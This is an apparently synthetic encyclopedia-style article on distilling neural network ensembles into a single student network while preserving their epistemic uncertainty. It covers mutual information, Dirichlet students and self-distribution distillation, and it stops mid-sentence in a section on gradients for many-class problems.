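# Distilling neural network ensembles into one network while keeping their epistemic uncertainty

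## What an ensemble's disagreement measures and what averaging discards

Ensemble distillation is a machine learning technique that replaces several neural networks, the teacher ensemble, with a single student network trained to imitate their predictions. Each network in the ensemble has learned the same task in a separate training run. Researchers have used the technique since 2006, mostly to get an ensemble's accuracy while running only one network. More recent work also aims to preserve the ensemble's disagreement. When separately trained networks give different answers to the same input, the training data probably did not determine the answer. A student that reproduced this disagreement would provide the same warning with a fraction of the computation.

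The output of a single ordinary network is a poor guide to whether an input resembles its training data. A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, but it can give a high probability to the wrong class. *Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues, 2015) fitted a tiny network to twenty points in a plane, ten from each of two classes. The network's outputs were close to 0 or 1 even in corners of the plane that held no training points, so the outputs alone could not distinguish a well-supported answer from an extrapolation.

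### Training a deep ensemble

The usual recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Training a network means starting from random values for its parameters and adjusting them in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. For a deep ensemble an engineer does this M times, each time with fresh random starting values and a fresh random order of examples. Every network gets the whole training set. Older ensemble methods often gave each member its own random resample of the data, but a resample of the usual kind contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their networks worse. They recommended M = 5 as a default. To predict, one runs all M networks on the input x and takes the plain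 average of their probabilities for each class y:

$$\bar p(y|x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y|x)$$

The average of the members' predictions is usually more accurate than any one member's. In one experiment on ImageNet, about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a single network ranked the wrong class first on 22.2% of test images. Averaging five networks reduced this to 19.1%, and averaging ten reduced it to 18.7%, so the first five gave most of the improvement.

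It is somewhat surprising that this works, since the members share their architecture and data and differ only in random numbers. The currently favoured explanation starts from the fact that many parameter settings fit a finite training set equally well. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) examines which of these settings training reaches. It compares small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 (50,000 labelled training photographs in ten classes) by counting how often two networks choose different labels for the same image. Networks from different random starts reached similar accuracy, but their parameter vectors were nearly orthogonal and their errors fell on different images. Predictions were much more similar among snapshots from a single training run, and among variants of one finished network made by adding noise to its parameters or randomly switching off some of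 its units. The contrast grew with harder datasets and stronger networks. This is why methods that use less computation by perturbing one trained network tend to show less disagreement than an ensemble of separately trained networks.

The same picture suggests why members agree on familiar inputs. The loss penalises every member for mistakes on the training data, so their outputs end up similar on and near that data. Far from the data, the loss doesn't constrain them this way, and each member's output depends on chance details of its training run. An ensemble should therefore agree in-distribution (on inputs from the same source as the training data) and disagree more as inputs move further out-of-distribution. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) describes this as the desired behaviour of an ensemble, but trained ensembles are not guaranteed to behave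 this way.

There is some evidence that an ensemble's disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and then ran them on images of letters. As they added members, the averaged prediction became less confident on letters but stayed confident on digits. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. This shows that disagreement tracks how well the training data determined the outputs of these particular networks, which is only loosely related to how unfamiliar an input would seem to a person. Members with the same data and architecture can also all be wrong together, and a student network can inherit only the uncertainty information that its teacher ensemble has.

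An ensemble of M networks needs M times as much memory as a single network, and M times as much computation for training and for each prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still treat deep ensembles as the standard against which to judge cheaper methods, though they note that part of the advantage disappears once each single network's confidence is properly corrected. For a large model, even one training run may strain a budget. Distillation removes the extra computation for prediction, which recurs for as long as the system is in use, whereas training happens only once.

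### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a handwritten digit is so smudged that careful readers call it a 4 half the time and a 9 the other half. The right prediction is an even split, and a million more smudged digits would not change it. This uncertainty comes from noise in the data and is called aleatoric uncertainty, or data uncertainty in some papers. Epistemic uncertainty, also called knowledge uncertainty or model uncertainty, comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. A digit classifier's uncertainty about a letter is epistemic. Someone deciding which new examples to pay experts to label should choose those with high epistemic uncertainty, since labeling smudged digits would waste money.

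Separating the two takes a measure of how spread out a prediction is. The standard one is entropy, which for a probability vector p over K classes is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all classes have equal shares. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two classes is 0.693 nats. The mutual information of an ensemble's prediction is then the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

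$$\mathrm{MI}(x) = H\big(\bar p(\cdot|x)\big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p_m(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term stands for total uncertainty. The second is the uncertainty that the members individually express, an estimate of the aleatoric part. What remains is above zero only if the members differ, and it serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. (Strictly, it is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network: how much, on average, knowing the label would reveal about which member's prediction was the right one.)

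Two members and two classes are enough to see it work.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

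In the second row, both members give each class a probability of 0.5, as they should for the smudged digit. In the third row, the members are nearly certain of opposite classes, so mutual information is about 0.64 nats, close to the maximum. The average is the same in both rows, so the average alone cannot distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one.

In the fourth row, the members favour different classes, but each does so weakly, so mutual information is very low despite the disagreement. Gillis and Trappenberg report this underestimate of epistemic uncertainty as one of several objections that have led researchers to propose alternatives, such as the average divergence between pairs of members. They also point out that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, because the same variability may count as aleatoric for one choice of features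 and epistemic for another. For example, some smudged digits would be easy to classify in a sharper photograph. Mutual information is still the usual measure of disagreement in classification, and most work on distribution distillation uses it.

### Mean distillation

The first methods for compressing an ensemble were not designed to preserve disagreement among its members. *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) observed that the most accurate models were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers, far too large for a hearing aid and too slow for a search engine, and introduced a way to compress them into smaller, faster models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) developed the idea and named it distillation.

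Hinton and colleagues' procedure, when applied to an ensemble, uses a transfer set, the inputs on which the student learns to match the teacher. This can be the original training set or a separate collection, and it needs no labels because the ensemble supplies the targets. Every member makes a prediction for each input, and the student is trained to output the average of these predictions. Hinton and colleagues call the averaged probabilities soft targets, and argued that they carry far more information than a bare label. For example, one image of a 2 might have a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 the numbers are reversed. These ratios show which digits resemble each other.

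To measure the mismatch between target and student one uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a target p and a student's prediction q it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

It is 0 when the two are equal and becomes very large when q puts almost nothing on a class to which p gives real weight. Swapping p and q changes the value, so the order matters. Mean distillation, training on the ensemble's average prediction only, minimises this divergence over the N inputs of the transfer set:

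$$L_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p(\cdot|x_i)\,\|\,q(\cdot|x_i)\big)$$

There is a snag with probabilities of one in a million: they hardly affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues got round it with temperature. A network's last layer produces a raw score for each class, the logit z, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$q_c = \frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

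Raising the temperature T above its usual value of 1 evens out the probabilities. With logits of 5 and 0, T = 1 gives about (0.993, 0.007) and T = 5 gives about (0.73, 0.27), so the second class now contributes noticeably to the loss. Teacher and student use the same raised temperature during distillation, and the student returns to T = 1 afterwards. The gradients from soft targets shrink in proportion to 1/T², so one multiplies that part of the loss by T² when combining it with the ordinary loss on true labels. At very high temperatures, with the logits centred on zero, the method reduces to matching logits by squared error, as Caruana's group had already done.

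This works well for accuracy. In a 2015 speech-recognition test, the student kept more than 80% of a ten-network ensemble's gain in frame-level accuracy. Uncertainty was a side issue until Korattikara and colleagues used distillation to get reliable probabilities, "especially away from the training data". Their teacher was the series of parameter settings that one long, deliberately noisy training run passed through, so it was not quite an ensemble in the sense above. These settings served as approximate samples from the Bayesian posterior (the distribution over parameter settings, given the data). The student trained alongside on one sample at a time, which avoided storing them all.

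*Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (2015) notes that the transfer set determines where a student's predictions will be accurate. For its twenty-point problem, it draws transfer inputs from the whole square region of interest, including corners with no training data. Digit images can't be covered this way, so it uses training images with random noise of standard deviation 0.001, which can hardly have produced inputs much different from the originals. The student's size also matters, since an average over many networks can be a more complicated function than any one of them. *Assessing the Robustness of Bayesian Dark Knowledge to Posterior Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a student with the teacher's architecture may fall short when posterior uncertainty is high.

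But no choice of transfer set or student size gets round the loss itself. Take the second and third rows of the table again. The target is (0.5, 0.5) in both, so the loss is the same and so are the gradients. Temperature does not help, because by symmetry the average stays at (0.5, 0.5) for every T. One might hope to do better by training the student against the members separately, without averaging first. A few lines of algebra show what happens for a student with a single output vector q:

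$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{MI} + \mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

The mutual information appears in the loss, but as a constant. It does not depend on q, so no training step can act on it, and the best available student still outputs the average. In the third row that student would sit at (0.5, 0.5) with a leftover loss of 0.637 nats. (The disagreement score that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used in 2016, the sum of the members' KL divergences from the average, is simply M times the mutual information.)

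The entropy of a mean-distilled student's prediction still approximates the ensemble's total uncertainty, which may be enough for a system that only has to pass doubtful cases to a person. But it doesn't distinguish uncertainty caused by noise in the data from uncertainty caused by disagreement among the ensemble's members.

### Students with room for disagreement

The algebra also suggests a remedy, which is to give the student a richer output than one probability vector. In 2019, Malinin and colleagues described the task of distribution distillation, in which the student is trained on the spread of the members' predictions as well as their average. If the student succeeds, every uncertainty measure computed from its output should equal the same measure computed from the ensemble.

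Their own solution was a Dirichlet student, which outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors. Other students output a distribution over logits. *Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) avoids choosing a family of distributions. Its multi-head student has one shared body and a separate output head to imitate each ensemble member, so the averaging takes place after the student has run. Generative students produce sample predictions on request, and interval-valued students give a lower and an upper probability for each class. A more direct method is to distil only the missing number, the members' average entropy. *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (Vadera, Jalain and Marlin, 2020) trains students to predict this average. Subtracting it from the entropy of the averaged prediction gives the mutual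 information.

Comparisons between these students rely on a handful of scores.

- Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the correct class, averaged over test inputs; lower is better.
- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere; lower is better.
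- Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each by its size; 0 would be perfect calibration, the agreement of stated probabilities with observed frequencies.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is for out-of-distribution detection the probability that a random out-of-distribution input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

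Negative log-likelihood, the Brier score and expected calibration error are all computed from the averaged prediction, so two students with the same average score the same, even if one has preserved the ensemble's disagreement exactly and the other has lost it. AUROC can reflect preserved disagreement if it uses mutual information as the uncertainty score. But it can also use the entropy of the averaged prediction, which a mean-distilled student provides too, so a high AUROC alone is weak evidence that distribution distillation has worked.

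## Students that output a Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet student has the same final layer as an ordinary classifier, with one logit for each class, but it converts the logits into a distribution over probability vectors. One can draw any number of vectors from this distribution, each imitating the prediction of an ensemble member. Malinin and colleagues named the method Ensemble Distribution Distillation (EnD²).

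A Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter per class, the concentration α_c. Its density at a probability vector π is

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\pi;\alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_{c=1}^{K}\Gamma(\alpha_c)}\prod_{c=1}^{K}\pi_c^{\alpha_c-1}, \qquad \alpha_0=\sum_{c=1}^{K}\alpha_c$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers between the integers. The ratios between the concentrations determine the average vector, and their sum α₀ determines how tightly the draws cluster around it. With two classes, concentrations of (50, 50) give draws close to an even split. With (1, 1) every split is equally likely, and with (0.1, 0.1) most draws put nearly all the probability on one class or the other. The average is an even split in all three cases.

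### How the training works

One first runs every ensemble member on every input in the transfer set and stores the results member by member, where mean distillation would store only the average. Malinin and colleagues used the original training images as the transfer set. The student then sees the same inputs, and its logits z give the concentrations α_c = exp(z_c), which are always positive. Training lowers the negative log-likelihood of the members' predictions, treating each prediction as a draw from the student's Dirichlet:

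$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ln\Gamma(\alpha_0^{(i)}) - \sum_{c=1}^{K}\ln\Gamma(\alpha_c^{(i)}) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{c=1}^{K}(\alpha_c^{(i)}-1)\ln p_m(c|x_i)\Big]$$

The members enter this loss only through the average logarithm of the probability that they give to each class. Setting the derivative to zero for a single input shows what the best fit has to satisfy:

$$\psi(\alpha_c)-\psi(\alpha_0) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln p_m(c|x)$$

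Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ, and the left side is the expected value of ln π_c under the Dirichlet. So the student matches the members' average log-probabilities, and its average prediction can differ somewhat from the ensemble's.

Logarithms also make the loss sensitive to improbable classes, even though these hardly matter. If a member's probability for some class rounds to zero, the loss is undefined, so Malinin and colleagues mixed each member's prediction with one part in 10,000 of the uniform distribution. The sensitivity increases with the number of classes. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) explains that this happens because the improbable classes produce the large gradients.

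The loss can be used with an ensemble too large to fit in memory. Vadera and colleagues applied it to a Bayesian teacher of about 100,000 sampled networks, updating the student as the samples arrived.

### Reading the uncertainty from the output

Once the student is trained, a single run gives everything the ensemble's predictions would have given, without any sampling. The average prediction is

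$$\bar p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0} = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

which is the ordinary softmax. Its entropy is the total uncertainty. The expected entropy of a draw, which estimates the aleatoric part, also has an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[H(\pi)] = -\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\big[\psi(\alpha_c+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)\big]$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the mutual information. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses the same formulas for students that are language models.

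Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so an ordinary classifier doesn't use the logits' overall level. In a Dirichlet student, that level sets α₀, which controls the spread. The student therefore has K − 1 numbers to represent the ensemble's average prediction and one to represent its members' disagreement. Representing disagreement with one number keeps computation low, but it also causes most of the method's problems.

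### The two-member example again

Take the two members that were nearly certain of opposite classes, (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99). By symmetry the two concentrations are equal, so call both of them a. The average log-probability is the same for each class:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.99+\ln 0.01) = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.010-4.605) = -2.308$$

The best fit must satisfy ψ(a) − ψ(2a) = −2.308, and solving this numerically gives a ≈ 0.244. The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693 nats. For the expected entropy, the formula reduces to

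$$\psi(2a+1)-\psi(a+1) = \psi(1.488)-\psi(1.244) \approx 0.026+0.234 = 0.260$$

The mutual information is therefore 0.693 − 0.260 = 0.433 nats, against 0.637 for the ensemble. The output of a perfectly trained Dirichlet student would show that the members disagree, which the output of a mean-distilled student can't. But it would understate the disagreement by about a third, and the difference would be counted as noise in the data.

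The shape of the distribution causes this. A Dirichlet with concentrations of 0.244 correctly has peaks at both ends, but about 38% of its draws give the first class a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, where neither member's prediction lies. These draws have high entropy and raise the aleatoric estimate from the ensemble's 0.056 to 0.260.

The same calculation for milder disagreements gives the following, with mutual information in nats.

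| Member 1 | Member 2 | Best-fitting concentrations | Mutual information, ensemble | Mutual information, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.24 each | 0.637 | 0.433 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 1.32 each | 0.193 | 0.156 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 12.5 each | 0.020 | 0.020 |

When the members differ only slightly, the fit is almost exact. If they agree completely, there is no finite best fit, because the loss keeps falling as the concentrations grow. The mutual information then approaches zero, which is the correct value.

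The middle row is the most awkward case for a Dirichlet. When both concentrations are above 1, a two-class Dirichlet has a single interior peak. Here the peak is at (0.5, 0.5), which neither member predicts. No choice of concentrations gives separate peaks at 0.8 and 0.2. A Dirichlet can have one interior peak or concentrate along the edges and corners of the space of probability vectors, and it has no other way to represent several groups of members with different predictions.

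With three or more classes there is another restriction. The variance of the probability for class c is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\pi_c)=\frac{\bar p_c(1-\bar p_c)}{\alpha_0+1}$$

so once the average is fixed, the single number α₀ determines the spread for every class at once. Suppose that all the members give "cat" a probability of 0.5, while half of them put the rest on "dog" and half on "fox". The ensemble is unanimous about "cat" and split on the other two. A Dirichlet with this average has to be uncertain about all three.

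### Why training needs temperature annealing

The loss above did not train successfully on image data as it stands. On training images the members are usually confident and right, so their predictions sit close to a corner of the space of probability vectors. A new student's logits are near zero, which puts its concentrations near 1. With ten classes and every concentration at 1, the chance that a draw gives a particular class at least 99% is 0.01⁹, or one in 10¹⁸. The student's distribution and the members' predictions barely overlap, and Malinin and colleagues explain that minimising a KL divergence is particularly difficult in that situation. (Maximising the likelihood is equivalent to minimising the divergence between the members' predictions and the student's distribution.)

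The remedy was to start training at a high temperature. Dividing every member's logits by T = 10 before the softmax turns (0.99, 0.01) into about (0.61, 0.39), so the most polarised pair in the table above becomes very similar to the mildest one, which a Dirichlet fits well. The student's concentrations become exp(z_c/T), which spreads its distribution more evenly. Training then lowers T to 1 so that the student has to fit the members' real predictions. On CIFAR-10, the temperature stayed at 10 for the first 30 passes through the data, fell steadily to 1 over the next 30, and stayed there for the last 30.

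Malinin and colleagues tried starting temperatures of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 and found that they needed at least 5, with no significant gain above 10. They did not test the annealing schedule extensively. Mean distillation worked better without annealing, at a fixed temperature of 2.5, so the difficulty seems to come from the Dirichlet loss. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) also uses annealing, for students with continuous outputs.

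The transfer set has another weakness, which annealing does not fix. An ensemble's members disagree less on images they trained on than on new ones, so a student that sees only training images learns from examples with unusually little disagreement.

### The image experiments of 2019

The main experiments used ensembles of 100 VGG-16 networks. Malinin and colleagues chose this simple architecture over more modern ones to keep the analysis clean. A later check suggested that 100 networks were unnecessary. An ensemble of 20 produced a better student than an ensemble of 5, but larger ensembles gave no conclusive further gain.

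The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (50,000 training images in 100 classes) and TinyImageNet (100,000 training images in 200 classes). Some students also received auxiliary images, taken from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 students and from CIFAR-10 for the other two datasets. These needed no labels, and training treated them exactly like the main images. The table gives classification error and expected calibration error on in-distribution test images, in percent. Lower is better for both. Figures for single networks and students are averages over three models.

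| | Single network | Ensemble | Mean-distilled | Dirichlet | Mean-distilled, auxiliary inputs | Dirichlet, auxiliary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, error | 8.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100, error | 30.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| TinyImageNet, error | 41.8 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.6 | 38.5 | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
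| CIFAR-100, calibration error | 9.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| TinyImageNet, calibration error | 18.3 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 7.2 | 14.9 | 7.2 |

The Dirichlet student was about as accurate as the mean-distilled one, a little worse on CIFAR-10 and a little better on TinyImageNet. Learning the spread of the ensemble's predictions as well as their average therefore had little effect on accuracy.

On CIFAR-100, the Dirichlet student kept only a bit over half of the ensemble's improvement in calibration. The calibration error was 9.3 for a single network, 1.2 for the ensemble and 4.9 for the Dirichlet student. The best-calibrated student on that dataset was a mean-distilled one with auxiliary inputs, at 1.9. Mean distillation also gave a lower negative log-likelihood on all three datasets (1.06 against 1.14 on CIFAR-100, with 0.88 for the ensemble). These results give anyone who only needs a good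 average prediction little reason to choose a Dirichlet student.

The main evidence for Dirichlet students comes from out-of-distribution detection. The test mixes ordinary test images with images from a dataset the models had not seen, such as LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. Where the next table gives two AUROC figures, the first uses the entropy of the average prediction as the uncertainty score and the second uses mutual information. Single networks and mean-distilled students have only the first.

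| Trained on, tested against | Single network | Ensemble | Mean-distilled | Dirichlet | Mean-distilled, auxiliary inputs | Dirichlet, auxiliary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 0.913 | 0.945 / 0.944 | 0.890 | 0.915 / 0.922 | 0.886 | 0.944 / 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 0.889 | 0.918 / 0.914 | 0.869 | 0.886 / 0.888 | 0.865 | 0.913 / 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 0.756 | 0.824 / 0.884 | 0.738 | 0.806 / 0.838 | 0.806 | 0.836 / 0.865 |
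| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 0.705 | 0.766 / 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.744 / 0.772 | 0.742 | 0.777 / 0.805 |
| TinyImageNet, LSUN | 0.675 | 0.697 / 0.693 | 0.687 | 0.696 / 0.704 | 0.688 | 0.692 / 0.703 |
| TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.717 | 0.752 / 0.788 | 0.731 | 0.748 / 0.767 | 0.731 | 0.741 / 0.753 |

The CIFAR-100 results are the most informative because the ensemble's mutual information was a much better score there than its entropy (0.884 against 0.824 on LSUN). The Dirichlet student showed the same pattern with lower values (0.838 against 0.806), so it had learned something about disagreement beyond what the average prediction contains. Adding auxiliary inputs raised the student's result for mutual information to 0.865, close to the ensemble's 0.884.

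In the CIFAR-10 rows, entropy and mutual information did equally well even for the ensemble, so a good AUROC there is weak evidence that the student preserved the ensemble's disagreement. Malinin and colleagues attribute this to the low aleatoric uncertainty of CIFAR-10 images, which leaves nearly all the uncertainty epistemic, so the two scores rank images similarly. Auxiliary inputs did not improve the TinyImageNet students.

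The auxiliary images and the out-of-distribution test images were all small photographs, so the auxiliary results don't show that a student handles unfamiliar inputs in general. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the student trained without auxiliary inputs had patches of low mutual information far from the data.

Mutual information is also the wrong score for detecting ordinary mistakes. Malinin and colleagues measured how well each score identified misclassified test images, using the area under the precision–recall curve (higher is better). On CIFAR-100, the Dirichlet student reached 68.3% with the probability of its top class and 63.4% with mutual information. The ensemble reached 67.2% and 57.6%, respectively. Mutual information measures disagreement among ensemble members, so it can miss mistakes on familiar kinds of images, where the members agree.

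### How the student's uncertainty differs from the ensemble's

AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked. Malinin and colleagues also compared the sizes of the uncertainties, which matched the ensemble's less well. On in-distribution images, the student trained on CIFAR-10 reproduced the ensemble's values closely, apart from a longer tail of highly uncertain images. On out-of-distribution images, its uncertainty was consistently higher than the ensemble's. Auxiliary inputs made the distribution of its mutual information more like the ensemble's, though still shifted upwards, and raised its total and aleatoric estimates further. Mean-distilled students mostly understated the total uncertainty on these images.

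Malinin and colleagues offer a two-part explanation. First, where the members disagree strongly, their predictions probably don't follow a Dirichlet; they might form several clusters or a crescent. Second, the loss becomes very large if the student gives almost no density to a region where some member's prediction lies, but rises only moderately if the student covers regions where there are no members. A student that can't match the shape therefore gets the lowest loss by covering too much.

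In the two-member example, the student's mutual information was too low because the total uncertainty was already at its maximum, so the excess spread could only increase the aleatoric part. With ten classes and an average prediction that is far from uniform, the total can rise too. The student's mutual information can therefore be too low or too high, depending on the case, so an alarm threshold chosen for the ensemble can't simply carry over to the student, even if the student ranks inputs just as well.

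Malinin and colleagues suggested a mixture of Dirichlets or a logistic-normal distribution (a Gaussian over logits passed through the softmax) as a more flexible output.

### Stronger networks

VGG-16 was already behind the state of the art in 2019. In the same work, a single WideResNet, a wider and deeper design from 2016, had an error of 18.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.3% for the whole VGG-16 ensemble. Mutual information also lost its advantage over entropy with the stronger networks. When the out-of-distribution images came from TinyImageNet, the WideResNet ensemble had an AUROC of 0.870 with entropy and 0.818 with mutual information, whereas VGG-16 had 0.766 and 0.817. If the teacher's disagreement is a worse signal of out-of-distribution inputs than its average prediction, a student that copies the disagreement accurately will have the same weakness.

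Stronger networks also make the training problem harder, because they fit their training images almost perfectly and with very high confidence. For this reason, Fathullah and Gales (2022), in *Self-Distribution Distillation*, could not train a Dirichlet student from an ensemble of DenseNet image classifiers on CIFAR-100.

In *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found a substantial loss of accuracy when they tested a later variant of the Dirichlet student, with a training target modified to make it more stable. On CIFAR-100 it classified 67.6% of test images correctly, against 81.4% for the teacher ensemble and 77.4% for a multi-head student. Its calibration error was 7.4%, lower than the multi-head student's 12.7% but far above the ensemble's 1.4%. Park and colleagues blame instability in learning the Dirichlet's parameters.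 They were proposing a rival method, and none of their classification scores measures how much of the ensemble's disagreement the student preserves.

### Training teacher and student together

To reduce computation and instability, Fathullah and Gales removed the separate ensemble. Their method, self-distribution distillation, trains one network as both teacher and student in a single run. Each image passes through the body of the network once. The resulting features pass through the final layer several times, each time multiplied by new random noise with a mean of 1, and these outputs serve as the teacher's predictions. The same features also pass through the final layer without noise to produce the student's logits, which determine its concentrations.

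Training minimises two losses at once. The first is the usual classification loss, which fits the noisy predictions to the true labels. The second is the KL divergence from a target Dirichlet to the student's, where the target is the Dirichlet that best fits the noisy predictions after slight softening (T = 1.5). Because the noise averages to 1 and the final layer is linear, the student's logits equal the average of the teacher's noisy logits. The two distributions therefore overlap from the start, and the method needs no annealing. The noise is discarded after training, which leaves a network with the same size and speed as an ordinary one.

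On CIFAR-100 without data augmentation (random flips and shifts of the training images), this raised a DenseNet's accuracy from 74.6% to 75.7% and cut its calibration error from 11.95% to 2.54%. An ensemble of five ordinary DenseNets reached 79.3% and 1.44%, but needed five times the computation. Part of the calibration gain may come from the built-in softening, since Fathullah and Gales note that adjusting the temperature after training easily reduces calibration error. With a WideResNet, accuracy rose only from 73.9% to 74.2%, which is within the variation between runs, and calibration error rose slightly, from 5.26% to 5.48%.

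The results for disagreement, measured by mutual information, were weaker. Fathullah and Gales used photographs of house numbers to test out-of-distribution detection. An ordinary DenseNet had an AUROC of 0.818 using entropy. The self-distilled network reached 0.860 with entropy but only 0.812 with mutual information, and its mutual information values did not match the ensemble's in size. The ensemble also did better with entropy (0.872) than with mutual information (0.850), and enlarging it to 20 members did not change that.

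Some weakness here is unsurprising because the noisy predictions all come from one set of parameters. Adding noise only to the last layer is especially limiting because every prediction depends on the same features. If the earlier layers map an unfamiliar image to the features of a familiar one, all the noisy predictions will be confident. *Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification With Stochastic Representations* (2023) uses similar self-distillation for datasets in which some classes have very few examples, but mainly to make the classifier more robust with the compute of a single model.

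Fathullah and Gales also trained five self-distilled networks in separate runs and distilled them into one student, in two versions. The first version outputs a single Dirichlet, fitted to all five teachers' Dirichlets at once. The second outputs a Gaussian distribution over the logarithms of the concentrations, so it can represent disagreement among the five teachers. Its uncertainties have no exact formula, so Fathullah and Gales estimated them from 50 samples. This takes little compute because the network runs only once.

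Both students had much lower calibration error than a mean-distilled student of an ordinary ensemble (3.24% and 1.39%, against 10.36%), with nearly the same accuracy. When mutual information was used to detect the house numbers, the single-Dirichlet student had an AUROC of 0.876, higher than the 0.851 of the five networks that taught it. The Gaussian student had only 0.745, although its output can represent more of the teachers' disagreement. Its uncertainties nevertheless followed those of its teachers closely, which Fathullah and Gales found surprising.

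## Many classes and continuous outputs

The image datasets in the 2019 experiments had at most 200 classes. ImageNet has 1,000, and a translation model picks each word or word fragment from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The original Dirichlet loss fails at that scale. In *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) could not get training to even begin converging. They traced the failure to the gradients and replaced both the target and the loss. Other researchers avoided the problem by having the student predict a distribution over logits instead of probabilities. This approach also extends to regression, where the output is a number and a Dirichlet distribution does not apply.

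### Why improbable classes dominate the gradient

Each training step moves the student's logits against the gradient of the loss. In mean distillation, the gradient for class k on one input is the student's probability minus the ensemble's:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{mean}}}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}-\bar p_k$$

If both probabilities are tiny, so is the gradient. For the Dirichlet likelihood it is

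$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \alpha_k\Big[\psi(\alpha_k)-\psi(\alpha_0)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln p_m(k|x)\Big]$$

The bracket compares logarithms of probabilities. Changing a class's probability from one in a thousand to one in ten million hardly affects the prediction, but it changes the logarithm by 9.2.

Ryabinin and colleagues analysed a simple case in which a new student has every concentration at 1, and the target assigns one class a probability of 0.9999 and divides the rest equally among the others. With 1,000 classes, the mean-distillation gradient is about −1 for the likely class and 0.001 for each of the others, so the likely class counts for as much as the other 999 together. The Dirichlet gradient is about −7.5 for the likely class and 8.6 for each of the others, so the likely class contributes less than a thousandth of the total magnitude.

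They summarised this balance in a ratio, where class 1 is the likely one:

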